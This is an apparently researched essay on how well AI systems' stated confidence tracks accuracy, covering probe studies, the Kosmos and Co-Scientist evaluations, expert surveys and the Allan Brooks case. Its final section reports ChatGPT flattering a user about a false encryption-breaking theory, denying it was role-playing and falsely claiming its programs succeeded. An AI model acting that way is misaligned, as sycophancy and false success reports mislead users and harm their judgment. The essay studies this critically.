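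They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between this probe's direction and the accuracy probe's was below 0.04. Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly at right angles, so stated confidence seems to draw on almost nothing that the accuracy probe uses. The two probes' outputs could still be correlated if the internal values they use tend to rise and fall together.

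Miao and Ungar also calculated the confidence and accuracy directions another way, by comparing internal states at high and low confidence and at high and low accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B only had to rate its confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Asking for the rating separately may therefore be safer, at least with small models like these.

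The gap can be partly closed. Miao and Ungar read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then adjusted its internal state to bring its stated confidence closer to that estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of stated overconfidence to a small group of components that do not respond to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting just ten of them brought large improvements.

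Probes may be less helpful for cross-field claims because training one requires questions with known answers. When Li and colleagues trained probes on mathematics, the gains in calibration did not consistently carry over to programming or factual questions. A claim linking two fields that nobody has connected before would probably be even further from the probe's training data.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

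Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with one of the possible answers. The answer was presented as the model's own in one version of the conversation and as the user's in the other. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

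On average, the models' confidence was higher for their "own" answer by 18.1 points when they gave percentages and by 26.8 points when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen.

The researchers, not the models, chose these answers, inserting each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of them were wrong. The extra confidence must therefore have come from the answer's place in the conversation and not from any reasoning behind it. Calibration improved when the answer was presented as the user's, but with so many wrong answers, almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved it. The result is weaker evidence that the change improves discrimination between right and wrong answers.

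When a model proposes a link between two fields and then rates it in the same conversation, it is rating its own answer, which can make it overconfident. An overseer can remove that source of overconfidence by asking about the link in a new conversation and presenting it as somebody else's suggestion.

### Knowing two facts but not their relation

A model may be accurate about each of two fields but not about how they are related. The closest evidence comes from questions that require combining facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B correctly answered 35.7% of one set of these questions and 22.4% of another. It gave more than 50% confidence to 92.2% of its wrong answers in the first set and 84.8% in the second. After training for calibration, those shares fell to 4.0% and 13.3%.

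Some of the wrong answers may have come from the model not knowing one of the facts. Lee and colleagues ruled this out in their analogy experiments by keeping only items for which the model knew both facts. A study that made this check and also measured stated confidence would come closer to testing confidence in cross-field claims.

Success in the source field is also a poor reason for confidence in the target field. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 pairs of science problems that need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the solver finds the pressure of a gas from the ideal gas law and the acidity of a solution from the formula for a weak acid. Both problems involve recalling a formula, substituting the numbers and calculating.

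The researchers then compared standard models with reasoning models, including GPT-4o-mini with o3-mini, and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning fixed at least one wrong answer in 69 pairs of problems, and in 63 of those it fixed only one. This somewhat overstates how separate the two skills are, because a model that could already solve one problem in a pair could improve only on the other. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. But if a model can carry out a procedure in physics and fail at the same procedure in chemistry, its confidence in chemistry should depend on its record there.

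### Claims without a known answer

All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew or could calculate. For a new claim, an overseer has to rely on signals that don't require knowing the answer, such as whether the model's answer changes when the question is reworded. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, which had correctly solved a multiple-choice problem about a complex number. Given the same problem in seven other forms, including a dialogue, a table of options and a Chinese translation, the model gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no readable answer twice.

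Bao and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how many other models failed it. Across two sets of competition problems, instability under rewording correlated with difficulty at 0.53 to 0.56. Token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next piece of text, correlated at only 0.24 to 0.26. The variation among several sampled answers correlated with difficulty nearly as strongly as instability under rewording did, at about 0.51, so some of that instability may be ordinary variation between attempts.

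A model can make the same mistake every time it answers a question, so perfect agreement between its answers doesn't mean they are correct. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) use agreement between repeated answers as a stand-in for correctness, but point out that it is not the probability of being right.

A more basic difference between disguised problems and cross-field claims is that the match in a disguised problem is guaranteed. Researchers constructed the graph and the student groups to have the same solution, whereas nobody could guarantee in advance that atoms would behave like tuning forks. Experiments with disguised problems therefore test whether models recognise a real match, but the greater danger with a cross-field claim is accepting a false one. Golsefid's impossible premises come closer to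 testing for that danger, and even the strongest of the four models did poorly on them.

The hard-easy effect probably applies more directly, because it requires only that confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly. If most new links between distant fields are false, as the medical evidence suggests, they belong with the hard questions, on which models are overconfident.

An overseer can also restate a claim in the vocabulary of each field and ask for the model's confidence in separate conversations. If the model gives 80% to the physicist's version and 40% to the biologist's, at least one figure must be wrong by 20 points or more, since the claim is the same. If it gives 80% both times, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because both answers could depend on the same faulty mapping between the fields.

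## Kosmos: how often an AI scientist's synthesis statements hold up

Kosmos is an AI system that analyses a scientific dataset, reads related papers and writes reports that combine the two. Edison Scientific, a company in San Francisco, released it in November 2025. Experts who evaluated Kosmos scored its synthesis statements, which combine evidence, much lower than its statements about the data or the literature alone. This separate scoring makes the evaluation useful for judging cross-field claims.

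### From a dataset to a report

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a dataset and a research objective from a scientist. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store, called a world model, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run takes up to 12 hours, and on average Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. It then writes up three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims, and links every claim to the code or paper behind it.

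In one run, Kosmos searched genetic data for proteins that affect scarring of the heart muscle. It found 32, and 31 of them also appeared in a separate analysis by human researchers. Both analyses ranked the enzyme SOD2 first. Kosmos then proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts the site where a small RNA molecule, miR-222, attaches to the SOD2 gene's transcript. The variant lies in the right region of the gene, and earlier research had shown that miR-222 attaches somewhere in that region. But the variant doesn't overlap any attachment site that current databases predict, so the link Kosmos drew between these two facts is probably unsound.

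### Accuracy by type of statement

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them into three types. Expert scientists then judged each statement without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited for it.

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
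| Literature | Searched for support in published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The paper gives only percentages, but these counts are the only whole numbers that fit all four. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true share that hold up could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

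The gap between synthesis and the other types is still probably real. If the type of statement made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). This assumes the statements are independent, which is generous, because they came from three reports and one mistake can affect several statements in the same report.

The scoring was also lenient in places. Experts could accept a literature statement if they found support for parts of it and the evidence on the rest was inconclusive. When a statement was too unclear to judge, the researchers clarified it and asked again, but an ordinary reader would have seen only the unclear version.

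For synthesis statements, unlike the others, the experts had to assume that the surrounding results were correct and judge only whether the inference followed from them. They found 57.9% of these inferences reasonable, but the share that are true could be higher or lower, because a reasonable inference can be false and a poorly supported one can be true. These statements also connect a dataset to literature on much the same subject. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for links between distant fields. It is probably lower, since linking acoustics to atoms requires more mapping than linking mouse brain data to papers on mouse brains.

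### Overtrusting the sentences that join evidence

Edison's launch announcement, *Kosmos* by Rodriques and Hinks (2025), said that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" were accurate. But this was the overall figure, and more than half of the statements behind it were about data analysis, while a conclusion usually depends on synthesis.

A reader who gives every statement 79.4% confidence is about 6 points underconfident in the data analysis and more than 21 points overconfident in the synthesis. This reader's expected Brier score on the synthesis statements is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

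The trouble gets worse when a conclusion needs all three types. Because the experts took the context as given, the synthesis figure works as a conditional probability, which is what the product rule requires. Suppose a conclusion depends on one data analysis, one statement from the literature and one inference from both, and that errors in the first two are independent. The chance that the whole argument holds is then

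0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579 ≈ 0.41

This is close to the 0.38 in the invented example at the start. In both cases, the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. But each of Kosmos's discoveries draws on eight or nine analyses and searches, so many of its arguments could fail at more than three points.

At the overall error rate, a run with 75 to 100 claims contains about 15 to 20 errors. Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to find them, so a person has to decide which claims to check first. In their sample, checking the synthesis statements would have found one error per 2.4 statements, compared with one per 6.4 for the other statements.

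### Whether the wording gave a warning

Readers would have had less of this work to do if Kosmos had marked its synthesis statements as less certain. Mitchener and colleagues describe a source link for each statement but no probability or confidence label. The prose does contain hedges. For example, one report describes its explanation of a diabetes-related variant as "plausible" and some of the supporting measurements as "variably powered".

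The examples published from the evaluation suggest that a statement's wording was a poor guide to its accuracy. One data-analysis statement described a correlation as very strong and significant, but the expert who repeated the analysis found that it was weak and not significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice.

One rejected synthesis statement was more cautious but still claimed too much. The share of polyunsaturated fats in one kind of membrane fat was 31.0% in mice that had cooled down, 30.0% in mice kept warm, and 30.6% in control mice, which did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos called the shift between the cooled and warm mice "modest yet coherent" and inferred that it could help protect brain cells in the cold. The expert acknowledged the hedge but thought the difference might be too small to matter. The expert also said that more detailed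 data could support the idea.

A few examples can't show how well the hedges matched accuracy overall, but the evaluators' general complaint was that Kosmos makes "excessively strong claims". Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, which would explain the inference about membrane fats.

Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations in longer runs, and that they often run it several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research. Readers therefore also need to know how many runs came before the reported one, because a striking correlation from the best of ten runs deserves less confidence than the same correlation from the only run.

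### An independent test in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked three of Kosmos's hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. Datasets on gene activity cover thousands of genes, so almost any outcome will correlate with some of them by chance. For each hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat therefore measured how often randomly chosen genes did at least as well as the ones Kosmos picked. The second hypothesis needed two tests because it named two genes, and they scored the third hypothesis in two ways.

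| Claim | Data | Result | Random picks that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how far radiation turns some genes down | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns other genes up | 16 cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict relapse of prostate cancer: order of relapse | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
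| The same twelve genes: size of the effect | 248 patients | hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

The first hypothesis failed. Kosmos had proposed that cells whose DNA-damage genes are more active beforehand would respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. The correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and three quarters of the random gene sets gave one at least as strong. The test could hardly have settled the matter anyway, because it used only four cell lines. With four, the chance of getting either a perfect match or a perfect reversal in rank order is one in twelve. Kosmos had nevertheless presented the link as an interesting discovery.

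The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. It was half right. CDO1 predicted the response clearly better than random genes did, but OGT predicted it no better than many of them.

Nusrat and Nusrat call the CDO1 result well supported and note that Kosmos drew on the literature about metabolism and stress as well as the correlation. But they tested it on the same data Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning some 20,000 genes, picking it would be unremarkable, because about 80 of them would have done as well. A second set of cell lines would be a much better test.

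The third result was ambiguous. A score based on the twelve genes identifies which of two patients will relapse first about 61% of the time, and few random gene sets did as well. But its hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with each extra point of score, was unremarkable compared with those of random sets. Random sets can predict relapse because many partly reflect how fast a tumour's cells are multiplying, which is itself a predictor. The first measure is probably the fairer comparison, because a hazard ratio per point also depends on how widely a set's scores vary.

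Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one uncertain result and one failure, but leave out OGT. If each gene's claim is counted separately, one of the four was well supported. Four claims are far too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them stay within one field.

### Later versions

Edison has since rebuilt the system. In *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026), the company calls the original "Legacy Kosmos" and describes its replacement as an agent that writes its own code and discusses the work with researchers as it proceeds. White and colleagues say that outside groups helped validate the new system's hypotheses as expert-level, but they give no new accuracy figures by type of statement. A September 2026 review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, still quotes the November 2025 figures. Newer models may well have raised the 57.9%, but nobody appears to have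 repeated the measurement.

The closest benchmark is BixBench3, which tests whether AI agents can carry out computational biology on the scale of a whole study. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page, updated in October 2026, gives results for 20 models, but the benchmark does not score synthesis statements separately. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that Robin, Kosmos's predecessor, proposed existing drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and that researchers tested its proposals in the laboratory, including in human retinal cells. Nature Asia notes that any such treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

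### A cancer drug for liver scarring

Google's Co-Scientist has produced a hypothesis that crosses fields more clearly, and a laboratory has tested it. The system uses several AI agents, built on Gemini 2.0, to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google has since released stronger models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers asked the system for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring, by acting on epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence.

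Experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses, each with a target and drugs that act on it. The researchers then tried the drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the lab. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat cancer.

The experiment also tested part of the mapping. The idea was that a drug that changes how cancer cells package their DNA might also usefully change DNA packaging in a scarring liver. According to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, vorinostat reduced by 91% the packaging changes that a scarring signal causes. All five drugs that worked in the study, including three already known to work against scarring, reduced these changes. These results are better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the reduction in scarring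 alone.

Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from 21% to 94%, and the experts' selection may have raised the success rate. The link was also less remote than it sounds, because laboratories had been testing drugs of vorinostat's type on scar-forming liver cells since the late 1990s. It is not known whether vorinostat helps patients.

Co-Scientist's record on leukaemia was more mixed. In a first round, which allowed drugs with earlier evidence behind them, experts selected five drugs, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against the disease. Experts chose three from that list, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against a non-leukaemia control, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control. The claim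 that KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells selectively is therefore true of the first line but not of the other two.

Gottweis and colleagues describe Co-Scientist as "reasonably well calibrated" in judging novelty, because it rated the KIRA6 idea as moderately novel and noted that others had already targeted the same protein in leukaemia. One rating can't establish calibration, and a novel idea can be false. Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. It compares hypotheses in pairs and updates the ratings after each comparison. The ratings could help an overseer choose what to test first, but they aren't probabilities that the hypotheses are true, and a false hypothesis can rank first if the others are worse.

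## Scientists and AI judges rating machine-made hypotheses

Testing whether a drug reduces liver scarring takes a laboratory, but a scientist can rate the hypothesis in a few minutes. Much of the research on machine-made hypotheses therefore relies on ratings from experts or from language models acting as judges. The largest survey so far suggests that these ratings are a risky standard for checking a model's stated confidence in cross-field claims, because scientists give higher probabilities to hypotheses that resemble their own.

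### Ideas drawn from the raters' own papers

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) of the University of Chicago asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had proposed for open questions in the scientists' own papers. The team started with 121,640 recent preprints, 88% of them in biology or medicine. OpenAI's o3-mini reduced each paper to background and an open question, leaving out the paper's answer. Twenty-six models then proposed answers.

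One question was why some studies find that gut bacteria shorten the lives of fruit flies while others find the opposite. The authors hypothesized that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed that the bacteria shorten life by speeding up the decline of the gut wall. Google's Gemma 3 12B proposed that the bacteria have no effect once all the flies take in the same nutrients.

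Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each scientist rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 on their own willingness to pursue them. Respondents resembled non-respondents in seniority, output and previous work with AI, but they all knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. The models included o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

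### Predicting that nothing will happen

Researchers had predicted no effect in 0.8% of their papers. Every model predicted no effect less often, nearly all of them in fewer than 0.4% of the puzzles. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Neither giving the models the paper's whole introduction nor letting them search the web closed the gap.

The prompt may be partly responsible, since it asked for "publishable" hypotheses and null results are hard to publish. The authors may also have had preliminary results that the models lacked. Training to follow instructions seems to contribute in some models but not others. After such training, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses, while OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

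For a cross-field claim, the equivalent of a null hypothesis is a prediction that part of the mapping fails in the target field. A model that rarely generates such predictions unprompted may describe an analogy without stating its limits. It could still assign a false claim a low probability when asked, so rarely proposing nulls is not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

### How AI judges compare with scientists

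Bao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research (which searches the web) rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability on the same scales as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale. A correlation of 0.35 means that the model's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

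The AI judges rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Telling the judges to use very low or very high scores where appropriate increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Such a judge gives strong and weak hypotheses nearly the same score, so it is little help to an overseer choosing which ones to test.

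The AI judges also scored AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36. Scores for feasibility and probability were about the same for both groups. The survey cannot show that the judges were wrong about novelty, because the scientists rated only the AI hypotheses. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) notes that human experts have sometimes found AI ideas more novel too. But the judges' scores may reflect a standard of novelty that they share with the models that generated the hypotheses.

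Another test used pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had rated one higher than the other. The table shows how often each method picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges scoring each hypothesis separately | 30–43% | 36–41% | 43–55% |
| AI judges comparing the two directly | 53–61% | 56–59% | 60–61% |
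| Qwen3-14B trained on scientists' ratings | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |

The ranges cover the three judges and, for the trained model, four fields. Scoring the hypotheses separately could do worse than a coin toss because the judges often gave both the same score, and ties counted as misses. Comparing them directly removed the ties, but the judges' choices shifted when the researchers asked whether B was worse than A instead of whether A was better than B.

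The trained model did best. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. But the model learned to predict scientists' opinions, so it will also have learned any systematic errors in them.

### Familiar ideas look more probable

One such error may be a preference for the familiar. Bao and colleagues measured how closely each AI hypothesis resembled the author's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer scored about a third of a point higher for probability and about the same amount lower for novelty. These figures compare hypotheses rated by the same person, so differences in scientists' generosity don't explain them.

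The survey's wording may have strengthened the pattern. The survey described a probable hypothesis as one that "should be intuitive", but a mapping from an unfamiliar field is rarely intuitive, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that 25% of some group of distant hypotheses are true but experts give each of them 10%. A model that states 25% for each is perfectly calibrated, but it would look 15 points overconfident if it were scored against the experts' ratings. Training it to match the experts would worsen its expected Brier score from about 0.19 to 0.21.

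Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis is an even poorer guide to whether it is true. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them much as other scientists did. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses like their own, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability.

### Whether the experts are right

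The scientists may have had good reasons for these probabilities. They had already written up their study when they answered the survey, so they often knew whether the evidence supported their own hypothesis. If it did, a similar hypothesis was more likely to be true than a dissimilar one. The record of literature-based discovery also suggests that distant links are usually less likely to hold, so an expert who rates them lower may be applying a sensible base rate.

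Researchers can only tell whether experts' doubts about distant hypotheses reflect knowledge or prejudice by testing the hypotheses. They would need to record experts' probabilities for near and distant hypotheses, then choose some of each at random to test. Suppose experts give a 40% probability to each hypothesis in a near set and a distant set, and 40% of the near ones turn out true. The experts are too hard on distant ideas if 60% of the distant ones turn out true, but not if 40% do, at least at that level of confidence. Random selection is important because scientists prefer to pursue ideas they already find probable and would otherwise test few of the others.

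*The Ideation–Execution Gap* comes close to this design, but it compares AI ideas with human ones rather than near ideas with distant ones. In the study, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas about language processing, and other experts reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports the scores for the 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Before execution, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 on average, against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas had lost this advantage, with average scores of 4.13 for AI and 4.78 for human ideas, a difference that was not statistically significant.

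Grant reviews offer much larger samples. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and followed the funded projects for at least five years. Scores from reviewers who had published on closely related topics predicted a project's later publications and citations, while scores from other reviewers did not. The close experts were generally accurate when they were negative, but they made large errors when they were enthusiastic because they tended to overrate work in their own area.

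Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found something similar at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the bias. According to the American Economic Association, Li treated a reviewer as close to a project if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Both studies support giving close experts' opinions some weight, although neither measured whether the research was right.

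In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest proposals scored a point or more below the most distant ones on a ten-point scale. Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

These results may fit with the Chicago survey if scientists are strict about their own subject but generous to answers that resemble their own. All the hypotheses in the survey concerned the rater's own subject, and only the similarity of the answers varied, so the survey didn't measure how a biologist would rate an idea from economics. If the pattern in the grant study carries over, someone who knows only the source field might overrate a cross-field claim because they don't know the target field's problems.

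### What people from outside a field can check

A benchmark called GPQA gives an idea of how hard it is to check claims in an unfamiliar field. It consists of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not easily reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts how people did when the benchmark was validated:

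| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Highly skilled people from outside the field, with web access | 34% |
| People with or studying for a PhD in the field | 65% |
| The same experts, after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed | 74% |

The outsiders spent more than 30 minutes on average. Assuming they guessed at random when they didn't know, they knew or found the answers to only about 12% of the questions. Ordinary claims should be easier to check because nobody designed them to be hard to look up. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the benchmark came out, and models have improved greatly since. An outsider who asked one for help today would be relying on a model to check another model's claims.

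Franzoni and colleagues explain that a reviewer who doesn't know a method has to take its supposed advantages on trust. A reviewer who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it might work in principle, but would need to know both to judge whether it is better than what others in the field have already tried.

### One expert from each field

A panel can divide up some of this work. The earlier proposal would use software for groundwater pollution to predict how a drug spreads from an implant. A hydrologist can confirm that the software works for groundwater and list its assumptions. A cancer specialist can explain how the drug leaves the implant and compare the software with existing methods. They can check much of the mapping by going through the hydrologist's list together. They may still miss an assumption too obvious to list, such as that the ground has no blood vessels to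 carry the chemical away.

Without such a conversation, their combined ratings could be badly misleading. In the four-part example at the start, the two specialists' ratings would average 95%, but the whole argument had only a 38% chance of holding.

*CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) reports a small evaluation of hypotheses from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that many others have since surpassed. Bouras had trained these versions on reasoning extracted from scientific papers. The cross-domain hypotheses applied computational methods to biological or clinical problems. Bouras rated 30 hypotheses alone, and then three outside reviewers, from clinical medicine, AI and computational biology, each rated 15. The table shows average overall quality scores out of 5, with the number of hypotheses in brackets.

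| Type of hypothesis | Bouras | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 3.45 (11) | 4.33 (5) |
| AI and machine learning | 3.08 (13) | 3.53 (5) |
| Cross-domain | 2.50 (6) | 3.67 (5) |

Bouras rated the cross-domain hypotheses lowest, but the outside reviewers rated them slightly above those in AI. The reviewers' totals for the two types differed by only two points across 15 ratings of each, so the difference means very little. Bouras also noticed that the model sometimes replaced the mechanism in the original paper with a plausible but different one, particularly in the AI and cross-domain hypotheses. Reviewers unfamiliar with the paper might not have noticed the substitution.

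The three reviewers' agreement score was 0.929 for scientific soundness but only 0.495 for novelty, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low agreement on novelty fits the finding in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) that evaluators interpret subjective criteria in ways that favour work like their own. Close agreement on soundness doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because they may all have responded to how logical the argument seemed, which a reader can judge without knowing whether its facts are true.

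*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects, saw other people's scores, and could then change their own. It made no measurable difference whether the other people's scores came from nearby or distant fields. Critical scores lowered evaluators' ratings more often than favourable scores raised them.

On a cross-field panel, members who behaved this way might give a specialist no more weight than anyone else, even on a point that only the specialist could check. Their sensitivity to criticism could be useful, since most links between distant fields are probably false, but it could also lead them to reject the few that are true. The experiments measured changes of opinion, not whether the final ratings were correct. Nobody appears to have tested whether a panel with one expert per field can separate true cross-field claims from false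 ones. Mathematics would be a practical field for such a test, because researchers could compare the panel's verdicts with checked proofs.

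## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: false confidence in a theory joining mathematics, physics and cryptography

Few people who get a cross-field claim from a chatbot can consult an expert in each field. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, tried to in May 2025, after ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption. He wrote to dozens of experts, and almost none replied. He also asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and each time it reassured him. The conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days. The New York Times investigated the transcript, and its article, the fullest account of the case, appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

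### From pi to encryption

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May with a question about pi. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), ChatGPT told him after only 36 messages that he had "pierced the veil". They developed a theory that ChatGPT called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers gain new properties as they change over time.

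Within two days, ChatGPT told Brooks he had something worth patenting. Within nine days, it claimed they had broken modern encryption and urged him to warn security agencies in Canada and the United States, which he did. It also proposed using the theory to levitate objects and talk to animals, and claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space.

Brooks kept questioning what ChatGPT told him. On 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-play that existed only within their conversation. He was essentially right, but ChatGPT denied it. When he asked near the end whether it could all be a hallucination, ChatGPT answered, "The work is sound."

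### What the leap to cryptography left out

ChatGPT first applied chronoarithmics to the knapsack problem, which asks which items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit. It then moved on to encryption. Pieced together from the two reports, the claim about encryption has the same four parts as the tuning-fork analogy:

| Part | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source field (physics) | Physical quantities change over time | True |
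| Target field (cryptography) | Designers base encryption on problems they believe take too long to solve | True |
| Mapping | Something in a cipher changes over time in a way that gives away the secret | Never specified |
| Conclusion | Chronoarithmics breaks standard encryption | Never demonstrated |

The theory's vocabulary included "resonance" from physics and "emergence" from the study of complex systems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas for the Times, said they blurred technical terms with their informal meanings.

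In RSA, a common form of encryption, a public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Neither the number nor its factors change over time. To apply to RSA, the theory would have had to identify something that does change and explain how tracking it reveals the primes, which it did not do.

The knapsack step has a different flaw. ChatGPT suggested that letting the items' weights and values change over time would allow new solutions. But the ordinary problem is the special case in which they stay the same. Any general method for the new problem would also solve the old one, so the change cannot make the task easier.

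A simple test would have shown that the encryption claim was false. Someone else creates a key of the size used in practice, keeps its two primes secret and hands over only their product, the public number. If the method works, it finds the two primes, and anyone can multiply them to check. The tester doesn't need to understand chronoarithmics. Milton reports that the one expert who replied to Brooks sent him puzzles to crack, but neither account mentions a solution.

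Brooks had to rely instead on tests that ChatGPT both devised and judged. DT Next reports that ChatGPT wrote real programs at first, but when they made little progress, it claimed success anyway. Brooks had no training in programming and couldn't tell that the claims were false.

### Why 50 reassurances added so little

A reassuring answer is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. ChatGPT reassured Brooks every time about a false theory, so the two probabilities must have been close. Suppose it always reassures people when their theory is true, and 98% of the time when their theory is false. Fifty reassurances, even if they were independent, would then multiply the odds that the theory is true by about 2.7. A theory that started with a one in 10,000 chance of being true would end up at about one in 3,600. Someone who assumed that each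 answer was independently right 70% of the time would multiply the odds by more than a billion billion.

The answers were not independent either, because a chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, which by then included all its earlier reassurances. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that models give more weight to the material in a conversation as it accumulates, sometimes enough to override what they learned in training. ChatGPT was also judging work it had helped to write, and models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own.

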